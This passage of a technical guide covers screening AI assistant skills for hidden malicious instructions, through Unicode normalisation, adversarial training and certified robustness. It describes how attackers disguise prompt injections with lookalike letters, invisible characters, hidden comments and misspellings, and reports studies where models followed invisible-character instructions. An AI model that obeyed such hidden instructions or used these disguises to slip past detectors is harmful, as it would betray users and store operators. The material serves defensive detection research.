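Converting all text to lowercase involves a similar tradeoff. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the prompt-injection detector discussed earlier, it would remove most of the false alarms caused by random capitals but roughly double the false alarm rate on unaltered requests.

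NFKC does not change the Cyrillic "о" because normalisation merges different ways of writing one character, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters are two characters that look alike. As *Data interference* (2025) explains, lookalikes have different codes and so different meanings. For example, the Russian word "сор" means "litter" and sounds like "sor". If normalisation merged the two alphabets, the Russian word would become the English word "cop".

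In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, NFKC did not help a detector of AI-written text, which still missed 41% of the samples with heavy lookalike replacement. Adding a table of common lookalikes reduced this to 2%. However, the table only restored the detector's original performance, which included labelling 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-generated at the default threshold.

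### Invisible characters

A scanner can't delete every invisible character, because some languages need them. In Persian, a mark called the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with this mark and "names of" without it. Malayalam needs the same mark in its word for "eyewitness". In Sinhala, the normal spelling of "Sri Lanka" requires the related zero-width joiner. Many emoji also use joiners to combine several characters.

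Some published cleaners would erase distinctions between words in a store's Persian or Vietnamese apps. *enclawed* (2026), a set of protections for AI assistants, deletes both joiners wherever they occur, which would turn the Persian "a letter" into "names of". *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text whose cleaner strips accents and removes all of Unicode's format characters, including joiners.

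The Unicode Consortium has a more precise rule, which allows the joiners only where they normally change how the text looks, such as between two connecting Arabic-script letters or in certain letter combinations of Indian scripts. It allows neither joiner between the Latin letters of "lottery". The test takes little time because joiners are rare. It is incomplete, though, since most of the sequences it permits in Tamil look the same with and without the joiner.

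*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether language models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Models without tools followed them at most 17% of the time, but tools made decoding much easier, and host agents usually have tools. For emoji, the paper advises filtering the specific patterns that attackers use to encode text rather than whole categories of characters.

If the scanner deletes a message written in invisible characters from its working copy, the detector receives harmless text but the host agent still receives the message. The scanner should therefore log what it removes, decode it where it can and send long runs of invisible characters to a reviewer. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) also recommends testing that the safety check and the production model tokenise these characters the same way.

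The same danger applies to instructions in comments that web pages don't display. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, removing hidden web content reduced attacks because the language model itself received the cleaned text. The removal increased processing time by 3.1%. A scanner that strips comments only from its own copy helps the attacker, because the model still receives the instructions that the scanner can no longer detect.

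### Lookalikes and mixed scripts

The Unicode Consortium publishes a data file that assigns each confusable character to a prototype, such as the Latin "o" for the Cyrillic "о". To compare two strings, a program splits accented characters into their parts, removes invisible characters, replaces each character with its prototype and splits the result again. This produces a string called a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. (The full procedure first puts text that runs from right to left into display order.)

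Skeletons work well with a word list. The digit 1 has the letter "l" as its prototype, so "wa11et" and "wallet" have the same skeleton and match even if nobody foresaw that spelling. But skeletons are less suitable for a classifier or an LLM judge, which needs readable text, because they may mix several alphabets and they alter ordinary English text that contains digits. The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization'" of identifiers. A short table of common lookalikes is better for producing readable text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, used one with 47 pairs.

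Even a short table of lookalikes would ruin a Russian text if the scanner applied it everywhere. The scanner can limit the damage by replacing Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones. It has to find these words before mapping the lookalikes, because mapping removes the evidence that scripts were mixed. A word passes the consortium's test if all its characters can belong to one script or writing system. Japanese passes although it combines three scripts, and digits count as part of every script. The table shows the test results for five forms of "Circle" that the consortium uses as examples.

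| Form | Passes the one-script test | Repaired by NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| All Latin | Yes | Nothing to repair |
| Three Latin and three Cyrillic letters | No | No |
| All Cyrillic | Yes | No |
| Digit 1 for the letter "l" | Yes | No |
| Letters from the mathematical alphabet | Yes | Yes |

The test catches only one of the four disguises. Comparing skeletons identifies the other two that NFKC leaves, but an all-Cyrillic string may be innocent. According to the consortium, so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike that a search for words with a lookalike in another script will flag many legitimate ones. The surrounding text helps to distinguish legitimate words from disguised ones. For example, an all-Cyrillic word that looks like "circle" is suspicious in an English paragraph but not in a Russian one.

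Honest writers also mix scripts within a word, usually in brand names such as "Toys-Я-Us". The consortium designed its rules for identifiers, where operators can be strict. Mixed scripts in an AI app's name, commands or web addresses therefore deserve more weight than mixed scripts in its prose.

The data file's mappings can change with each Unicode version, so the operator has to recompute the word list's skeletons after an update. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, the blogger paultendo quotes one implementer who called the default list "extremely buggy" and had to add at least seven exceptions for ASCII characters and 12 for Greek.

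### Correcting spelling

The missing "t" in "lotery" is the hardest change to repair, because the scanner has to infer which word the publisher meant. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) used a small neural network to do this before the text reached a classifier. The network predicted each intended word from the first and last letters of the written word, the set of letters between them and the neighbouring words.

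They tested the word recogniser on film reviews with BERT, a language model that was then among the best for such tasks. Their attacker could swap, drop, add or replace one letter inside a word, and tried every such change until the classifier labelled the review differently. This lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser raised it to 75.0%. With two changed letters, accuracy was 24.6% without the recogniser and 68.0% with it.

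Pruthi and colleagues compared several ways for a word-recognition network to handle words it didn't know, and the most accurate did not give the best protection. Asking a second network with a larger vocabulary produced the fewest wrong words, 6.9% against 10.6% for replacing every unknown word with "a". But replacing them with "a" gave higher accuracy under attack, 75.0% against 73.0%. It left the attacker fewer options, since thousands of misspellings became the same word.

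That replacement also erased names that were spelled correctly. This lowered accuracy on undisguised text from 89.0% to 84.0% in a test where the classifier had to decide whether the sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same thing. Leaving unknown words unchanged kept accuracy at 89.0% and gave almost the same protection against two changed letters (81.5%, compared with 82.5% with replacement). Leaving them unchanged is clearly better for AI apps, because their unknown words include commands, packages and web addresses.

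Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, limited the attacker's options further. They grouped 100,000 common words so that words with a misspelling in common tended to share a code, and the classifier received only the codes. For example, "aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or "abet". If both words have the same code, the attacker gains nothing from the ambiguity.

The attacker in this study could change one letter in every word, which gives a sentence as short as "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million versions. Most of these versions map to the same few codes, so a program can test every coded version and check whether any such misspelling would change the classifier's verdict. Robust accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier gets right in every allowed version. The table gives averages over six language tasks.

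| System | Accuracy on normal text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random misspellings too | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The last figure is the robust accuracy. The other three come from a limited search, and a more thorough attacker would lower them. Accuracy on normal text falls by 10.1 percentage points because the groups merge words with different meanings. For example, a classifier that receives "at" in place of "abet" loses a word that matters for detecting crime. If accuracy on benign apps fell by the same amount, a marketplace with 897,000 benign skills would get about 90,000 more false alarms.

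Both studies used classifiers that are now several generations old, and newer models differ widely in how much help they need with spelling. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a test of moderation models on Singapore English with random misspellings, punctuation and capitals. The F1 score of LionGuard 2 fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 64.0 to 52.2. An older version of LionGuard improved from 58.4 to 64.2. Random errors are a weak test, but a developer should measure how misspellings affect the detector before adding a spelling corrector, because a corrector may do harm and would help little if the detector is an LLM judge that already reads misspelled words.

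### Recent tests of cleaning

*Baszta* (2026), the closest recent test to app screening, put a text cleaner in front of a Polish safety classifier. The cleaner replaced Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes with Latin letters, closed up spaced-out words, shortened repeated letters and turned digits back into the letters they resembled, but left web addresses, emails and numbers alone. Altering 520 prompts in six ways lowered the classifier's average F1 score across harm categories from 0.496 to 0.405. The cleaner recovered about three-quarters of that loss. It also cut the share of changed predictions from 8.7% to 3.0%, and to zero for lookalikes.

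This is close to a best case, because the researchers had chosen both the alterations and the rules that reversed them. The experiment in *Antares-Smaug* (2026) avoids part of this problem. The researchers based one of its cleaners on four known families of disguise and froze its code before they had any results for the families they had held back. The study's subtitle summarises the outcome as "Sanitisers Miss Unseen Generalisations". An operator should expect the same of any cleaner and budget for updating it.

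Cleaning can also protect honest developers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, zero-width characters made one simple detector wrongly flag 98.5% of human writers, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0%. *NormDetect* (2026) tested ten edits that left the wording of 1,000 human-written documents unchanged. With normalisation, its detector flagged no documents under nine of the edits and one under the tenth. People often copy invisible characters from web pages without noticing, so cleaning can help honest developers even when nobody is attacking the store.

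Removing lookalike characters restored detection less when the disguise had also changed words. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its normal level when the attack used only lookalikes, but to between 16% and 91% when it also swapped words.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* trains its classifier on raw text and cleans only the text it has to judge. An earlier version also cleaned the training data, which removed the disguised examples the classifier could have learned from.

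### Code and the copy that users receive

Changing a character in prose usually makes the text slightly harder to read, but in code it can change what the program does. Converting code to a skeleton makes the variables "x1" and "xl" identical. Python applies NFKC to variable names but not to text in quotation marks, so a scanner that normalises a whole script alters strings that Python leaves unchanged. Scanners should parse scripts as code and apply to each part only the conversions that the language makes. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* notes that normalisation can miss lookalikes inside marked code blocks, so code embedded in prose needs attention too.

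Preprocessing should never correct spelling in code. Attackers sometimes publish harmful packages under names that differ by a letter from those of popular packages. If a skill installs such a package, a spelling corrector would replace the misspelled name with the trusted package's name, removing the evidence.

If the detector checks only a cleaned copy and the store delivers the original, the detector has approved a text that no user will run. Delivering the cleaned copy would fix this mismatch, but it would break some scripts and damage Persian text. It is safer to deliver the original, base the verdict on both versions, and record a fingerprint of the exact files that passed.

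### Three policies

Write *c*(*x*) for the cleaned version of app *x*. An operator can use it in three ways.

| Policy | Flags the app if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and classify | The detector flags *c*(*x*) | Misses whatever cleaning deleted |
| Classify both versions | The detector flags *x* or *c*(*x*) | Raises more false alarms on unusual text |
| Reject on difference | *c*(*x*) differs from *x* | Rejects legitimate text |

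Rejecting any text that cleaning changes works even if the detector can't interpret the disguise, but it also rejects honest text, which often changes too. *Attacking Only Half the Data* added zero-width characters to documents and then cleaned them, and 97% of the documents returned to their exact original form. The other 3% differed because NFKC normalization had changed characters that were there from the start.

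If 3% of the 897,000 benign skills in the earlier example changed in this way, the policy would reject about 27,000 of them. The share may well be higher for skills than it was for those documents, because skills contain emoji and symbols. At the rate VirusTotal found, only about three of the example's 3,000 malicious skills would have text hidden in invisible characters, so lookalikes would have to be very common to make the policy worthwhile.

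Classifying both versions is the best default. The MCP filter mentioned above checks each of its 93 patterns against four versions of the text: the original, a normalised one, one with repeated characters shortened and one in lower case. If cleaning uses only the Unicode steps, classifying both versions takes little extra computation, because the detector needs a second run only for files that cleaning has changed. New false alarms can also arise only in those files.

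If a small classifier handles odd characters poorly, though, running it on the raw text brings back the false positives that cleaning had removed. The operator can run that classifier on the cleaned text only, and use the word list and the LLM judge to check both versions.

A few differences, such as invisible characters between Latin letters or a Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin command, are suspicious enough to hold an app whatever the detector's verdict. *Unvalidated Trust* similarly recommends requiring approval when such characters appear near code. For name registration, the Unicode Consortium describes a "soft no", a refusal that the applicant can appeal by supplying more information. A similar appeal would let a developer explain an unusual brand name, and the operator would learn from each successful appeal which rule is too strict.

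## Training a detector on disguised examples

Cleaning repairs respelled words, but it can't turn "a draw in which ticket holders win money" back into "lottery". To catch such disguises, a developer can train a detector on disguised malicious apps as well as ordinary ones. Nearly all the evidence on this method, called adversarial training, comes from conventional malware, especially Android apps. There it greatly improved detection of the disguises used in training, but often helped much less with others.

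### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, such as the weights it gives to words, to make its average error on labelled examples as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the error on each example with the worst error that a disguise could cause:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *x*′ in *T*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an app in the training data and *y* is its label. *T*(*x*) is again the set of versions an attacker could make, now limited to those that keep the app's behaviour. A detector with parameters *θ* gives version *x*′ the score *f*(*x*′; *θ*), and the loss *L* measures how far that score is from the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss among the versions in *T*(*x*), E averages these losses over the training apps, and the outer minimum gives the parameters that make the average smallest. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos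 and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for Android malware, where *T*(*x*) contains modified versions of the program that still work.

A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For the spam filter in the earlier example, the loss on "claim your lottery prize" is 0.13 for the plain text, 0.91 with the misspelling or the invisible character, and 0.97 with the Cyrillic "о". If *T*(*x*) contains only these four versions, the inner maximum is 0.97, the loss on the Cyrillic version.

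Training then changes the weights to reduce that loss. For this type of classifier, one step adds the same amount to the starting value and to the weight of every piece in the text. With a step size of 0.5, the amount is 0.5 × (1 − 0.378), or 0.311. This raises the spam probability of the Cyrillic version from 38% to 88%, as high as the plain text's was before training.

The Cyrillic "о" is one of the pieces that gained weight. If a harmless Russian text contains the letter ten times and no other piece with any weight, and the classifier counts every occurrence, the text's spam probability rises from 8% to 72%. The classifier has partly learned to detect an unusual character instead of spam, and this would look like a success in a test on disguised spam alone.

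The detector mistakes disguise for harm because the developer altered only malicious texts. If half the malicious training apps contain lookalike characters but only 1% of the benign ones do, lookalikes are 50 times as common in malicious apps, and the model will treat them as evidence of malice. The developer can remove this association by making the same changes to benign apps and keeping their benign label. The developer needs to do the same with packaging, since tests by Ji and colleagues showed that detectors can mistake it for harm too.

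In practice, training only approximates the inner maximum. A short sentence can have millions of misspelled versions, so training uses the worst one that a search finds. The true maximum may be higher, and ruling that out requires a proof.

### The training loop

The developer should divide the apps into training and test sets before disguising any of them. All versions of an app, and all near-copies from the same campaign, should go in the same set. Otherwise the detector can do well on the test by recognising apps it was trained on.

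Next, the developer generates disguised versions of the training apps and runs the malicious ones in a sandbox to check that they still do harm. A disguise that breaks the payload leaves a harmless app labeled malicious, and training on such apps makes the detector raise false alarms. This could happen often, since more than a third of the skills that Guo and colleagues generated with covert instructions failed their runtime check.

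The detector then trains on a mixture of ordinary and disguised apps. In full adversarial training, the program generates new disguised apps against the current model throughout training. Adversarial retraining takes less compute because it adds only one batch of disguised apps to the data and trains the model again. That batch was designed to evade the old model, so the retrained model may still miss other disguises. Repeating the process a few times with a new batch each time is a reasonable compromise.

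Running disguised examples in a sandbox can take a long time. At one minute each, running five disguised versions of each of 3,000 malicious skills takes 250 hours of computing per round. Android researchers have the same difficulty. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) report that changing an app's feature values takes less than a tenth of a second, while attacks that produce a working app take more than 200 seconds. They cut the longer time to about one second per example by calculating the effects of the permitted changes in advance. Even then, training a neural network took around 15 hours for a single pass through the data.

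To test the detector, the developer should leave some classes of disguise out of the training data. The developer might train on misspelling, rewording and dilution and test on encoding and splitting, then swap them in the next round. Results on the familiar classes show whether the detector learned from the examples, and results on the omitted classes show how much it is likely to help against a disguise nobody has thought of yet. The final detector can be trained on every class.

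### Changes that leave a working program

Researchers developed much of adversarial training on images, where almost any small change to the pixels produces another valid image. A malware classifier usually receives a list of features extracted from a program, and changing the list doesn't produce a matching program. Drebin, an Android detector that many later studies use as a baseline, records whether an app has features such as particular permissions, system calls and network addresses. Switching "sends text messages" from yes to no might fool Drebin, but malware that makes money by sending text messages needs that feature.

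*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints that an altered object must meet to represent a real attack. The paper covers software in general, and the last column of the table applies its constraints to AI apps.

| Constraint | Conventional program | AI app |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker can make the change automatically, for example by adding code | A publisher can make it within the package |
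| Preserved behaviour | The program still passes tests of what it does | The host agent still carries out the harm |
| Plausibility | An analyst would take the program for a genuine one | A user would still install the app |
| Survival of preprocessing | Removing unused code doesn't undo the change | Cleaning the text doesn't undo the change |

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour by a set of tests, which can miss changes they don't cover. The researchers also point out that changing an app to add one feature usually adds others. For example, an added function may need a permission, which may make the app look more suspicious.

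Many published attacks violate one of these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues cite one that added unused permissions to an app's manifest, where a simple check can find and remove them. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that many earlier methods for altering Android apps produced files that failed to build or lost their original behaviour. A detector trained on such examples may become robust to attacks that no one could carry out.

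Prose instructions are easier to alter than compiled programs because any sequence of words is at least valid text. The difficulty is keeping the behaviour the same, since a host agent may ignore a reworded instruction or carry it out differently. If preprocessing cleans all text before it reaches the detector, the developer can leave out disguises that cleaning completely reverses and use the sandbox time for the rest.

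### Protection against unfamiliar attacks

Drebin uses a linear classifier, which adds up weights much as the spam filter does. Demontis and colleagues tried to protect it with Sec-SVM, a version whose training spreads the weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features to lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues then tested both classifiers on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. According to *Adversarial Patterns* (2022), they successfully disguised every malicious app they tried, against both classifiers, and each altered app took minutes to make on average. One piece of added code can change many features at once, so counting changed features had overstated the attacker's work.

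Early attempts at retraining gave mixed results. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes networks retrained on 20, 100 or 250 altered samples. In some networks, the error rate on altered malware rose again as more samples were added, to as much as 79%. Later work was more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences, and adversarial training was the only one that did not perform worse on malware than on images. In *CARE* (2024), simple adversarial training raised detection of altered samples above 95% on security datasets and barely affected detection of ordinary samples, but it protected against only one attack method.

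Bostani and colleagues examined this limitation by training more than 1,000 models on two collections of Android apps. They altered malicious test apps with two attacks that obey the constraints a program must meet to work: PK-Greedy, which requires full knowledge of the classifier, and EvadeDroid, which requires none. The table shows their results for a neural network that used Drebin's features. The last two columns give the robust accuracy that they attribute to the training.

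| Examples added in training | F1 on ordinary apps | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 88.9% | – | – |
| PK-Greedy | 89.1% | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.4% |

Training the network on PK-Greedy gave it almost no protection against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA, which changes feature values without checking that a working app could have them, protected it nearly as well against PK-Greedy and far better against EvadeDroid. Realistic training examples are therefore not always the best. On a smaller and denser set of features, though, training with EvadeDroid protected the network well against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues found that protection carried over when the training examples and the attack changed many of the same features. For an AI app detector, this suggests checking whether the training disguises alter many of the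 same words and files that attackers alter in practice.

The results also show that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier is not necessarily the most dangerous. In most cases, neural networks hardened with a third method, PGD, resisted EvadeDroid less well than they resisted PK-Greedy, even though EvadeDroid uses no information about the classifier. The kinds of change an attacker can make can matter more than knowledge of the model, so a developer should test against several attackers that use different methods. A developer should also try several training settings, because in one set of experiments, raising the number of feature changes allowed in training from 50 to 55 reduced a decision tree's robust accuracy from 58.1% to 18.8%.

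Comparisons between detectors need to take account of how robust each one was before the training. Bostani and colleagues use this measure:

relative gain = (robust accuracy after − robust accuracy before) / (100% − robust accuracy before).

A detector that improves from catching 20% of disguised apps to 60% and one that improves from 80% to 90% both have a relative gain of 50%, because each closes half the gap to 100%. The store also needs the final detection rates, because the first detector still misses 40% of disguised apps, while the second misses 10%.

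A defence that resists a limited attack can still fail against a stronger one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) compared a plain neural network with seven defended versions on a dataset of 23,196 Android apps. The plain network, and the four versions that relied only on a second model to spot altered apps, failed more than 90% of the time when the attacker changed fewer than ten features. The two versions that relied on adversarial training alone were more robust when the attacker could make only a few changes, but with no limit on changes, the attack succeeded against them 99.45% and 96.62% of the time.

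The best defence, PAD-SMA, combined adversarial training with a second model. In earlier tests using 15 attacks, the attacker succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on changes. The new attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 89.79% with up to 50 and 94.56% with no limit.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered features rather than the apps themselves and gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, so their figures probably overstate the danger from real publishers. The results with unlimited changes are the least informative, because enough changes can give malware almost the same features as a benign app. The results with few changes are more worrying, because a defence that a few changes can defeat has little value.

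Training on a better attack can help considerably. McFadden and colleagues trained a program to choose which changes to make to a malicious app, then used the altered apps for adversarial training. This reduced the success rate of both their own attack and an older one to below 17%, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. A detector trained only on the older attack was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. But the protection weakened when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the developer had not used in training.

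A hardened detector can also lose robustness when it is updated. Ma, Shen and colleagues, in *Concept Drifts, Detector Evolves*, trained Drebin and two other detectors on Android apps from 2020 and tested them on apps from the next five years. F1 scores had fallen by about 0.1 late in the first year, and by about 0.3 on average after the second. Developers therefore have to keep adding recent apps to the training data. McFadden and colleagues found that doing this in the usual way restored a hardened detector's performance on new apps but reduced its robustness. An update procedure that included adversarial training in each round preserved both.

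### The cost in accuracy on ordinary apps

Adversarial training can also increase errors on undisguised apps. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey across many fields, lists the loss of ordinary performance as one of the method's four main challenges. The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. When Bostani and colleagues trained neural networks with different attacks, the networks' F1 scores on ordinary apps changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The F1 score of a linear classifier using Drebin's features fell from 86.1% to 72.6% when they trained it on PGD's altered feature values, but only to 85.1% when they used PK-Greedy's working apps. They suggest that impossible examples pull the classifier's boundary into regions where benign apps lie.

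The evidence is not entirely consistent. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied models that read program files directly. According to Bostani and colleagues' summary of the results, training on unrealistic examples made these models more robust but significantly less accurate on ordinary files. For a linear or other simple classifier, it is safer to train on examples that work as real apps, or to allow only a few changes to each training example. With a neural network, the developer can start with a small share of altered examples and increase it while errors on ordinary apps stay acceptable.

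F1 is a poor guide to that limit because it doesn't show how many benign apps the detector flags. In a contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025), the organisers scored a detector's robustness only if it flagged no more than 1% of benign apps. They then measured its recall after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes. A store can use the same procedure with a stricter limit, since 1% of the 897,000 benign skills in the earlier example is 8,970 false alarms.

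Whether a small increase in false alarms is acceptable depends on how many attackers use disguises. Suppose adversarial training raises recall on disguised apps from 20% to 80%, doesn't change recall on other malicious apps, and adds half a percentage point to the false positive rate. The table shows the effect on the same collection, which has 3,000 malicious skills.

| Share of malicious skills disguised | Extra malicious skills flagged | Extra benign skills flagged | False alarms per extra detection |
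|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4% | 25 | 4,485 | 178 |
| 10% | 180 | 4,485 | 25 |
| 100% | 1,800 | 4,485 | 2.5 |

The first row uses the share of malicious skills in which VirusTotal found deliberately hidden text. When disguise is that rare, few operators would accept the extra reviews. If disguise became common, the same detector would be well worth the extra reviews. An operator could train it in advance and deploy it when regular sampling shows that disguised apps are getting through.

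### Language models as a source of examples

A language model can quickly write thousands of disguised examples, which would be impractical to write by hand. The best evidence that training on such examples helps comes from work on malicious JavaScript. Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* describes a detector retrained on 10,000 scripts that a language model had rewritten from phishing code from 2021 or earlier. Its detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 onwards rose by 10%.

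The test used scripts that criminals released later, which makes the result more convincing than a test on more rewrites by the same model. However, Unit 42 gives no false positive rate, and it compared the retrained detector with one that had no additional data, so adding 10,000 more real scripts might have helped as much. The later scripts also had not been written to defeat the retrained detector.

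For AI apps, language models are useful mainly because they are good at rewording prose, which is the disguise that cleaning can't repair. But they may soften a harmful instruction or leave it out, so the sandbox check is still necessary. Rewritten text can also have a recognisable style, which the detector may learn if only the malicious apps were rewritten. Rewriting benign apps with the same model removes this clue. A developer can check for any remaining effect by using a different language model to write the test examples.

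### Detectors for AI apps

No published study appears to compare a skill detector with and without adversarial training. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard model that checks text for other language models, comes close because its training data included altered examples, but its error rates don't show how much worse it would have done without them.

*SkillScreen* addresses a related question, whether a trained skill detector can recognise kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. It reports that, with the threshold set to catch 99% of malicious skills from unfamiliar attack families, the detector flagged 20% to 25% of benign ones. That was substantially better than the word-based classifier and LLM judges in the same test. But if one skill in 300 were malicious, fewer than 2% of the flagged skills would be malicious, so the detector could only serve as a first filter. Reducing its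 false alarms on skills from unfamiliar sources would require training on more varied benign apps, because adding disguised examples would not fix them.

*Pretext* (2026) reports that attackers still succeeded often against a skill detector that learned new rules of thumb from earlier attacks.

The data for a proper experiment already exist. Guo and colleagues' benchmark has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, enough to begin training once the developer removes near-copies. *SkillSieve* (2026) describes 100 disguised skills that could be used for testing, with 20 in each of five classes, including encoding, lookalike characters and splitting across files. All 100 hide credential theft inside a harmless template, so they can't be used to measure how well a detector recognises other kinds of harm. Twenty skills per class is also too few to estimate recall precisely. If a detector caught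 18 of the 20, its true recall on that class could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

Developers who use a commercial LLM judge often can't retrain it, but they can revise its prompt in response to its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues did this for Skill Vetter, its average F1 score improved in eight of nine test settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points. Because no training run is needed, developers can respond quickly when a new disguise appears. As with training, they should test each revised prompt on classes of disguise that weren't used to write it.

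## Proving that a few edits cannot change the verdict

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against disguises that its search didn't find. A certificate is a proof that no disguise within a stated limit can change the verdict. For text and program files, researchers usually set the limit as a number of edits.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The misspelling "lotery" is one edit away from "lottery", and so is "lottery" with a Cyrillic "о" or an added invisible character. The spelling "wa11et" is two edits away from "wallet".

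A certificate with radius *r* guarantees that

*D*(*x*′) = *D*(*x*) for every *x*′ within *r* edits of *x*,

where *D*(*x*) is again the detector's verdict on app *x*. The certified radius is the largest *r* that the method can prove for that app. It errs on the side of caution, so an app with a certified radius of 5 might in fact withstand 50 edits.

Checking every altered version of a file is infeasible unless only a very small number of edits is allowed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del* that a file has more than 10³⁰⁸ versions within 128 byte edits. Their method, randomised deletion, needs only a few thousand runs of the classifier.

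### Voting on incomplete copies

The method makes many copies of the app and randomly deletes characters from each copy, each with the same probability *p*. A classifier labels each incomplete copy, and the majority label becomes the verdict. The developer trains the classifier on incomplete copies too, since it will never be given a whole app.

A few edits can't change many votes, because most copies no longer contain the edited characters. Let *m* be the share of copies that the classifier labels malicious, and suppose a publisher replaces *r* characters. Imagine copying the original and the altered app in pairs and deleting the same positions from both. The copies in a pair differ only if at least one replaced character survives. All *r* of them vanish with probability *p*ʳ, so at least that share of the pairs is identical and gets identical votes. Even if every other vote changes, the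 altered app's share *m*′ satisfies

*m*′ ≥ *m* − (1 − *p*ʳ).

The malicious verdict holds while *m*′ is above one half, which is certain if

*p*ʳ > 3/2 − *m*.

The bound also covers insertions and deletions. A character that the publisher inserts is missing from a copy of the altered app with probability *p*, and a character that the publisher removes is missing from a copy of the original with the same probability. Huang and colleagues derive the same bound differently, by matching copies through the longest sequence of characters that the two apps share. In their analysis, substitutions are the worst case.

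Suppose the classifier labels 95% of the copies malicious, so *p*ʳ must exceed 0.55. With *p* = 0.9, *p*ʳ is 0.59 for five edits and 0.53 for six, so the certified radius is 5. With *p* = 0.99, it is 0.553 for 59 edits and 0.547 for 60, so the radius is 59. The radius is larger if the publisher can only add characters or only remove them.

| Deletion probability | Any edits | Only additions | Only removals | Any edits, unanimous vote |
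|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 63 | 229 | 68 |

The last column gives the largest possible radius, which is reached when the vote is unanimous. A better classifier can't raise the radius beyond that, so the developer has to delete more to get a larger one.

### The cost for short texts

At *p* = 0.99, each copy of a 500-character instruction keeps about five characters. No classifier could recognise a phishing assistant from five scattered letters, so the 95% vote in the example would never occur and the radius of 59 could not be reached. At *p* = 0.9, each copy keeps about 50 characters, but the chance that all seven letters of "lottery" survive in a given copy is one in ten million.

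At *p* = 0.99, a million-byte program file keeps about 10,000 bytes, which may be enough to identify the type of program. The method therefore suits long binaries much better than short prompts.

Long prose poses a separate problem because the payload may be only a small part of it. If the payload is 50 characters long and *p* = 0.99, about 60% of the copies contain none of it. The classifier can then label most copies malicious only if it also flags some that contain only harmless text.

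### Results on Windows programs

Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. They used two datasets: Sleipnir2, which they assembled from public sources, and VTFeed, which came from files submitted to VirusTotal.

| Dataset | Deletion probability | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
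| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

The main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, on Sleipnir2 with a deletion probability of 99.5%. This means that 91% of the test files got a correct verdict and a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Roughly another 5.5% got a correct verdict but had a smaller radius. The method's ordinary accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than the unprotected network's.

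Accuracy fell much more on VTFeed, by 12 points at a deletion probability of 99%. Even a unanimous vote certifies only 68 bytes at that setting, so the study has no VTFeed result comparable to the 91%. VTFeed is probably more representative of what a store receives, because it came from two weeks of live submissions, while the benign half of Sleipnir2 came from installing about 300 software packages on a clean machine. But VTFeed is also easier than real screening, because its makers left out files that between one and 39 antivirus engines had flagged.

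A detector can work with 0.5% of a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because some signals, such as file size or the frequency of certain bytes, survive heavy deletion, and others occur in several places. An AI app whose only malicious content is one sentence has neither kind of signal.

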